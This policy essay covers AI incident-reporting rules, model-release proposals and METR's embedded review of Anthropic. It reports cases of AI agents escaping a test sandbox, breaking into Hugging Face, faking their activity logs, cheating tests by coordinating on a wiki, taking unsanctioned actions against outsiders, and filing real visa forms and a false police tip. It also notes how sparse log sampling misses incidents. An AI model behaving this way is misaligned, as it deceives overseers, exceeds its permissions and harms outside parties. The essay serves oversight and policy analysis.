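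Arguments are harder to compare across companies than numbers, but writing one takes more thought. An official can look for the weakest step in an argument and ask about it, as METR did with Anthropic's report. The standard reserves indicators of insider threats for regulators, since publishing them could help the insiders. The best reporting would probably combine a few fixed numbers every month with a full argument for each important new model.

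A company could still give false answers. Charnock and colleagues think it would have little reason to, because regulators could later use the written record against it. That may be too optimistic when the fine is so small and honest answers might delay a valuable model. Someone outside the company would therefore have to check at least some of the answers.

### Releasing a model before it helps build the next one

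In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes a way to get more outside scrutiny without relying on reports. Amodei suggested in November 2026 that a company should have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would require every company in the industry to release the new model to the public for at least 90 days during that wait. A company could still delay a release while it built safeguards, but it couldn't use the model to build a successor in the meantime.

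The rule would restore the signals that are lost when a company keeps a model to itself, and three months of public use would reveal more than any quarterly summary could. It would also counter a trend Patel expects, in which releasing the best models becomes less attractive to companies as progress speeds up, because preparing a model for customers slows research and each release may provoke a political reaction. By then, he argues, a company will expect to earn more from reaching superintelligence first than from selling its current models.

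The obvious objection is that a criminal could jailbreak a released model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) and get help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Patel replies that a company whose safeguards can't stop this has even less reason to trust the model to build its successor, where a failure could be worse. He thinks making a model safe for the public is only part of making it safe to build the next one. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates this as a rule to take the smaller risk before the bigger one.

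This reply works well against a company that says it cannot control its model but uses it for research anyway, and less well when the danger comes from the user. An obedient model might do careful, honest research for the company's staff and also help a terrorist who found the right wording. Known employees are much less likely to try that than the most determined of a billion outside users. For example, if the companies had released a model that could find the weaknesses in the December cryptography findings, attackers might have found them too, before banks and governments switched to newer standards. Under Patel's rule, the companies would have had to wait for the switch, remove the skill, or build safeguards strong enough to block it. They could not have used the model in their own AI research in the meantime, though Patel would probably consider that delay a benefit.

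The rule would also be difficult to write because it depends on what counts as using a model to build its successor, which could mean designing experiments, fixing a bug in the training code or summarising a meeting about it. The released model might also differ from the one staff use. Patel's example would let Anthropic use Mythos for AI research once Fable, a related model, had been public. But if the released model has stronger safeguards and fewer permissions than the internal one, outsiders could miss the behaviour that matters most. Some internal models may be too large to offer to customers at a reasonable price, and a company might build one only to teach smaller models.

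A release would also help competitors, including foreign ones that the rule doesn't bind. Patel suggests public models could refuse to do advanced AI research during the wait. Rivals could still train their own models on the public models' answers to other questions.

The rule's effect on the pace of development is hard to estimate. If a company needs 90 days to train each model and must then wait 90 days before using it to build the next, it can complete about two generations a year instead of four. But its staff could keep working during the wait with older models that had already completed theirs, so the slowdown would be smaller. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need the company to report which models it had used to build each successor, and when.

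## Reports on incidents

A company's regular reports describe how it uses its models and what could go wrong. When a model does something that nobody at the company wanted, the company may have to report that separately, but only if the event fits the law's definition of a reportable incident. It is doubtful whether the most serious known incident of 2026 fits California's definition.

### What the laws count as an incident

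A critical safety incident is an event that a frontier AI law requires a developer to report. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define it in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone copies, alters or gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
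- One of the catastrophic risks that the law describes comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

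Only the deception clause can produce a report before anyone is harmed. Arnold and Llerena object that the government would learn little new from a law limited to large disasters.

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". An incident counts as serious only if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

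| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Any of the four events above | The same | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident |
| Who receives it | Cal OES, the state's emergency office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
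| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) is the source for New York's deadline, and Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) for California's 24-hour rule. The Code gives companies two days to report damage to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

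The EU also requires much more detailed reports, which must explain the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause, whereas the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. The EU's penalty is the only one large enough to matter to a frontier developer. If a company earned revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a year, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be about $2 billion.

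California's *SB 53* requires Cal OES to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers, which costs companies nothing. A victim who suspects that an AI agent caused a break-in can therefore report it without waiting for the developer.

### Near misses that fall outside the definitions

Most events that would help a regulator anticipate a disaster are near misses, in which something went wrong but caused no serious harm. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim count events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents. US federal agencies took a similar approach in October 2026, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

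Hoefer (2026) describes the main definition, that of a "super intelligence control incident", in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise measures meant to limit its task or preserve human oversight. An event counts even if nobody outside the company notices it, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

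Four imaginary cases show how much the choice of definition matters:

| Event | California and New York | EU Code | Voluntary federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days | A cybersecurity incident |
| A model leaves its test environment, and staff stop it before it does any damage | Report only if it deceived the developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably no report | A control incident |
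| A monitor blocks the model just before it gets out | Probably no report | No report | A near-miss |
| Researchers find that a model can break a widely used cipher | No report | No report | Neither |

The theft of a frontier model's weights is an emergency even if the thief takes a year to do any harm, so its omission is the worst gap in the state laws. The cipher meets none of the definitions of an incident because the model did what its researchers asked. A discovery like this belongs in a report on capabilities, and a regulator who relied on incident reports would never learn of it.

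### Three incidents, and when people knew

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 are well enough documented to test the rules. The deadlines below treat each law as though it had been in force, although New York's wasn't:

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The German-language wiki | The UK institute's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main activity | 8 to 19 July | 24 May to 2 July | 25 to 28 July |
| The organisation saw signs | Late May | Unclear, but weeks before the public | 28 July |
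| The organisation knew what had happened | 20 July | Unclear | Between 28 July and 5 August |
| Authorities knew | Of the break-in by about 16 July, and of OpenAI's role by late July | Unclear | 28 July, since the institute is part of the government |
| The public knew | Of the break-in on 16 July, and of OpenAI's role on 21 July | Early September | By 5 August |
| California's deadline | 4 August, if the deception clause applies | No duty | No duty |
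| New York's deadline | 23 July, on the same condition | No duty | No duty |
| EU Code's deadline | 25 July, if the breach was serious enough | Probably no duty | No duty |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI was running the test with the usual safeguards reduced. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

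It is hard to say when OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May one internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service, but the leaders handling it didn't know what that team had seen. They fixed the service and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

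Hugging Face detected the intruders itself, told law enforcement and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected it to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day in a post that described an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg that OpenAI also told law enforcement and other authorities. The FBI would not tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had contacted it.

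On 10 August a Cal OES official told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, so the law required a report only if the deception clause applied, which has three parts.

The definition requires that the model used deception against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Painter told senators that the agents had spent days concealing their cheating. This part of the definition now looks clearly satisfied, but Cal OES gave its opinion 16 days before the paper was published.

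The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would falsify their logs, so this exclusion probably doesn't apply. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that overstates the exclusion.

The remaining question is whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement the hardest to meet, because the hack fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But the law's catastrophic risks include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control, and this incident involved both. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" for the world. The better reading is that the company should have reported it, but a court could easily disagree,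 and a company's lawyers could in good faith advise against reporting.

If OpenAI did have to report, the deadline is uncertain too. It was 4 August if the 15 days ran from 20 July. But the 15 days may start only when a company discovers the deception, which OpenAI knew of by 26 August at the latest. The deadline would then be 10 September or earlier. By either date, newspapers had published more about the incident than the law required OpenAI to include in its report.

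Under the EU Code, OpenAI could argue that the model chiefly responsible was an internal prototype that it never placed on the market. That defence is incomplete, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also reproduced part of the attack and copied private data. Whether the breach was serious also matters, and it very likely was, since the intruders gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

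A rule that covered near misses would have made the greatest difference. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days what its team saw in late May, the report would have been due by mid-June, nearly four weeks before agents got into Hugging Face. An official might not have understood the report or acted on it. But somebody senior at OpenAI would have had to read and sign it, and the people who restarted the tests in July might then have known about the message board.

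### The German-language wiki

While some agents were writing to one another inside OpenAI's network, others were posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents began posting there on 24 May and a human moderator started clearing up on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July.

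OpenAI didn't tell the public about the edits. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found them in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray agents, and reported them to Reuters, which published the story in early September. By then, OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to CTech's summary of Reuters' reporting. The company replied that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that incident. It also said the industry lacked clear standards for disclosing such behaviour.

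OpenAI had already had a chance to mention it. After the Hugging Face hack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked the company whether it knew of any similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported Ryan as saying that the company refused to answer. A New York legislator then asked whether OpenAI had been answering questions from the EU's regulator, which has legal powers, while stonewalling Congress.

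No reporting law clearly covered the wiki incident. The agents injured nobody, and filling a neglected website with notes isn't serious harm to property. They were apparently using it to cheat on tests, which is a kind of deception against the developer, but it would be hard to argue that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

Yet it may have been the more useful warning. Willison presumes that the edits stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down. If he is right, someone at OpenAI knew that agents were coordinating on an outside website more than two weeks before other agents did much the same thing while getting into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline from 22 June would have expired on 7 July. However, the only evidence for this is a gap in the edits, and OpenAI hasn't said when it found out.

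### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier models. From 25 to 28 July, it ran cybersecurity challenges with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the agents targeted real people and organisations. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's finding of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts. These actions came from ten of the attempts, according to CyberScoop, and included an effort to get harmful code into a real software project. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

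The AI Security Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, as it usually did in such tests, so they had not escaped. It noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, according to Paubox (2026), and had published a technical report by 5 August. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this happened, and worked with the site to remove what the agents had left behind.

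So the institute made the quickest full disclosure of the three, although none of these laws required it to report anything. The US state laws and the EU's rules place the duty on developers, and the institute only tests other organisations' models. Anthropic and OpenAI had no duty either, since there was no serious harm and the agents had deceived strangers rather than their developers. A private testing firm in the institute's position would also have been free to say nothing, and a company hoping to avoid awkward reports could have its riskiest tests done elsewhere.

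OpenAI announced its own incident on 21 July. Four days later, one of the world's most knowledgeable AI testers began a run in which agents attacked outsiders, so knowing about an incident at another organisation evidently isn't enough to prevent one.

### Whether federal law has caught up

Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm (*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 16 September 2026). Some general laws cover particular cases. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule now applies to Anthropic but not to OpenAI. Every state also requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. Neither rule would cover an agent that escaped but read no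 personal data and cost the company little.

In early October, Anthropic disclosed several incidents involving its own models. During testing, one model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Another model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide.

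In response, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up that month, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Soon afterwards it gave a defence official, Emil Michael, the job of designing a process for this. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day. Hoefer describes all this as a system still being built. No statute backs the task force's requirement. A developer that said nothing would annoy the White House, which can be expensive for a company with government contracts, but no published rule sets a deadline, a form or a fine.

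Several bills would change that. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have developers file a first report quickly and add details later, according to Rep. Moran's office. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Ted Lieu two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require reporting and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). In September the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought any AI safety law might be unlikely to pass before the November election. As of early December, there is still no general federal duty to report.

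OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*), and it wants California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). These requests may be sincere, but the changes would also put OpenAI's rivals under the scrutiny that it now faces alone or almost alone.

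No US authority has a team whose job is to investigate such incidents. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise, and that the only people known to have examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Wijk and his two colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the signs in late May and OpenAI's discovery on 19 July. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. They could establish what the agents did, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what the company knew and when.

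### Voluntary channels

The main private channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The last category is wider than any in the incident laws. A company that found its model could break a common cipher would have a reason to tell the other members, even with no incident to report.

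The agreement's weakness is that outsiders can't see whether companies use it. The Future of Life Institute found that details of its implementation and use were unclear. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's, which suggests that several companies were running similar tests with similar weaknesses. A confidential note from OpenAI in early June might have helped them, and OpenAI may have sent one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* stresses getting timely notice to the right people, but companies can warn each other without warning a regulator.

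In September 2026 the United States and China announced a hotline for AI incidents. It could be valuable if runaway agents from one country attacked systems in the other, because the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But a government can pass on only what it knows. If an American developer's AI agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the US government could have learned of it from the Chinese government before it heard from the developer.

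### Whether mandatory reports teach companies not to look

The main objection to mandatory reporting is that it punishes the companies that monitor their models most carefully. They find more incidents than companies that monitor less, and each incident they report brings questions, bad press and perhaps a lawsuit.

The events of 2026 give the objection some support. OpenAI published far more about its incident than the law required. California's attorney general opened an investigation, a Senate subcommittee invited the company's chief executive to a hearing (he declined), and an advocacy group sued the company under the state's computer-access law. Developers that disclosed nothing faced none of this, though KQED noted in July that they might have had incidents too. At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley suggested that companies should pay for any damage their systems cause. That is reasonable,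 but it would make an honest incident report even more useful to people suing the company.

California's deadline adds to the problem because it starts when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic's false police tip went out in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September. It told the police in early October, so it could easily have met a deadline that started on detection, even though more than two months had passed since the event. Even a company that checked its logs only once a year could still comply.

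It doesn't have to lie, either. In AISI's tests, 10 of the 122 attempts involved unsanctioned actions. If the institute had reviewed a random tenth of the attempts, it would have had a chance of roughly

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

of seeing none of them. It could then have written, quite honestly, that it had found no problems.

Defenders of mandatory reports answer that the law can make reporting cheaper and hiding more expensive. Suppose a company expects that reporting an incident will cost it C, and that if it keeps quiet, the incident will come out anyway with probability p. It would then pay C plus a fine. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if

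fine > C × (1 − p) ÷ p

In an invented example where C is $50 million and p is one in four, the fine has to exceed $150 million, which is 150 times California's maximum. The EU's maximum could easily be large enough. But if confidentiality and legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, the fine would only have to exceed $15 million. The example shows why neither protection nor punishment works well alone.

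For decades, American pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to a NASA programme have usually been able to avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, as long as the mistake was unintentional and there was no crime or accident. An AI law could treat near misses in the same way. The protection should cover the report but leave the underlying logs open to investigators and courts, so that a company couldn't make evidence unusable by putting it in a report. It also shouldn't cover incidents that harmed someone else, so that Hugging Face, for example, could still sue OpenAI over an incident that OpenAI had reported.

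Companies would probably report many more near misses than anyone could investigate. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. For minor events, a monthly count with a few examples would be enough. For serious ones, Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice at first and a full account once the company has dealt with the emergency.

A fine for concealment still can't punish a company that never knew about its incidents, so companies must also have a duty to look for them. They should have to keep logs, monitor at least a stated share of their agents' activity, and report that share alongside the incidents. The SEC refused to make reports of margin defaults wait for a written notice. An AI regulator could similarly run the reporting deadline from when a competent company would have noticed the incident, even if the company in question didn't. The voluntary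 federal practices already include keeping tamper-resistant logs and finding root causes, so Congress could make those parts compulsory without designing much from scratch.

The objection is therefore a good argument against a bare reporting duty backed by a small fine, which is roughly what California has, but a weaker one against a law that also requires monitoring. Ziosi expects incidents to become more frequent as models improve, and likewise wants California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious ones.

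Outsiders can detect some incidents at companies that don't look for them. Hugging Face noticed the agents before OpenAI's alarm detected them, and a volunteer moderator was deleting their notes from the wiki three months before Reuters wrote about them. In both cases the agents had reached somebody else's computers. When an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, as OpenAI's did for much of May and June, there is no victim to complain and no website to search. Only the company holds the logs that contain the evidence, so a regulator who wants to know whether the company's reports are complete needs someone who can read those logs.

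## Evaluators and auditors working inside companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The evaluator can read the logs behind an incident report, ask an engineer what a number means, and notice what a summary leaves out. The best test of this arrangement so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR aimed to measure AI R&D acceleration, meaning how many times faster the company was improving its models than in an earlier period, and to estimate how much of the change came from AI.

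### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, so the investigation took a little over half a year of one person's time. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

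METR saw far more information than Anthropic publishes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). The list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staff numbers and data on how employees used AI.

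One of the most useful items Anthropic gave METR was the date each model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this date puts an unreleased model on the same timeline as the public ones. It is also the nearest thing to a start date for internal deployment, and neither California nor New York requires a company to report it.

Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and METR neither requested nor received permission to use the unreleased models itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR therefore relied on scores that Anthropic had measured. If Anthropic had run a benchmark badly, METR could have found out only from an inconsistency in the records or from something a researcher accidentally revealed.

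METR had a different mix of access when it assessed one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. It tested the model directly over ten business days and could read its reasoning, but it relied for most of its evidence on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member (METR, 2026). An evaluator would need both kinds of access at once to check Anthropic's figures properly.

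### The pace of improvement

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa relay these results from METR's assessment:

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster have scores risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
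| Result with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including evidence that is not public | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. In one year, it made almost as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

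The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The company may also have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025. These doubts are serious, but nearly all are about the size of the acceleration, and none of METR's published variants shows Anthropic slowing down.

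Mowshowitz writes that adding newer internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That change is small relative to the uncertainty. The internal models matter more for the shape of the trend. Someone who saw only public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at the old pace. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change of pace looks more likely.

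METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but much less sure how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. METR's figure of 80 percent is its own subjective estimate for October 2026, and it thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began.

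If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the earlier rate

So Anthropic would have sped up a little anyway. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". This alone made the interviews worthwhile, because you can't tell from a benchmark score whether a person or a model had the idea.

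The assessment covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, a qualification that is often omitted. For example, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which is a fair headline but leaves out both the kind of task and the range.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research is twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor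 of 2 overall".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times using a leading indicator from the private version. It thinks Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the figure as about two rather than below two.

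| Published | Statement | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public report: "not yet by a factor of 2" | Below the threshold |
| Never in full | Anthropic's private report: just below two, but plausibly above | Close to even odds |
| Early November 2026 | Anthropic to investors: it "may imminently meet" the threshold | Nearly there |
| 5 November 2026 | METR's review: the July models had plausibly crossed it | Perhaps there since July |

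Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure research progress to within 2 percent. If the 1.97 was proportionally as uncertain as METR's later figure of 1.9, the chance that the true number was above 2 would be about 46 percent. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which reduces the chance somewhat, but a reader of the public report would have guessed that the chance was close to zero.

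The two sides may also have been measuring slightly different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's assessment compares the present pace with an earlier one. On METR's own October figures, these comparisons give different answers:

pace now ÷ earlier pace = 2.0

pace now ÷ pace now without AI = 2.0 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

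The threshold uses the fastest pace sustained earlier, so the 2.0 would fall to 1.8 if Anthropic had once sustained a pace a tenth faster than METR's baseline. But the threshold also counts a doubling that the company expects, and a company at 1.97 on a rising trend has good reason to expect one. Cotra's view that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which she formed without seeing the redacted parts, seems the better reading as of October. For July, either reading is plausible.

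Self-reported thresholds are therefore least reliable near the threshold, where they matter most. A company far below its threshold can credibly say so, and one far above it would find that hard to deny. Close to the threshold, the answer can depend on the baseline, method and wording, which the company chooses knowing what crossing would oblige it to do. This can bias the published answer towards "not yet" even if no one lies.

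A regulator could fix much of this with a better form. The form should ask for the company's best estimate, its range, and the probability that the company has crossed the threshold. It should also require the same numbers in the public and confidential versions unless the company states a reason to withhold them. Anthropic had evidently worked out most of this for its private report.

METR's correction also came late. The August report covers events up to 15 July, and METR published its correction 113 days after that, on 5 November. At the recent pace, time horizons would have doubled in that time. An official who had the private report in August could have asked about the 1.97 figure within a month.

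Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private report and letting it publish the number that undercut Anthropic's public wording. Anthropic could have redacted that number too if it had wanted to bury the matter.

### What METR could say about the redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

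METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists some of the table's entries for evidence that METR saw but couldn't describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR therefore looked for bottlenecks, and Lorica reports that it found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but we don't know which ones it considered. METR wrote that even some of the gaps were difficult to describe, because a clear description would have revealed the confidential information.

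Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The reason is good as far as it goes, since a public account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help every rival do the same, which people who worry about the pace of AI should not want. But a company that cared only about its lead over competitors would redact the same passages and could give the same explanation.

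Redactions have mattered less on other subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI act against their developers' wishes. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about misbehaving agents is embarrassing, but a rival can't use it to train a better model. Because evidence about the pace of research is commercially valuable, the public is likely to see least of it when the pace is rising.

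Outsiders can't settle one current dispute without the missing evidence. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's faster pace is a late gain from training models to reason. METR attributes most of it to AI, but its reasons are redacted. Those reasons may completely rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, but readers have to decide how far to trust METR without seeing them.

Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists can then judge the evaluators, and a company finds it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Other developers can also copy safety methods that work, which they rarely learn about privately because sharing details with a competitor is awkward and legally risky. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than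 would be ideal".

A company can also withhold evidence from the public without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether leaving them out was appropriate. An agreement that covers only deletions doesn't address such omissions, so the evaluator should also be free to list evidence left out of the draft.

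### What earlier reviews achieved

By the spring of 2026, METR had been reading Anthropic's private reports for about a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what the public version would leave out. That spring, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the public text to change to match.

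When METR reviewed the February report on automated research, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The survey was small enough that one answer could matter, and an official who received only the summary would not have noticed the error. METR also objected that the report's argument ignored the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do the whole job alone. Eight months later, METR was measuring such a speedup.

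In both this review and the one in November, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but criticised how the company had supported or described it. Anthropic may be right about the risk but careless with its evidence, or an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may find it easier to fault the reasoning than the conclusion. The February case favours the first explanation, because METR had its own evidence for the conclusion.

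### Pledges, audits and internal auditors

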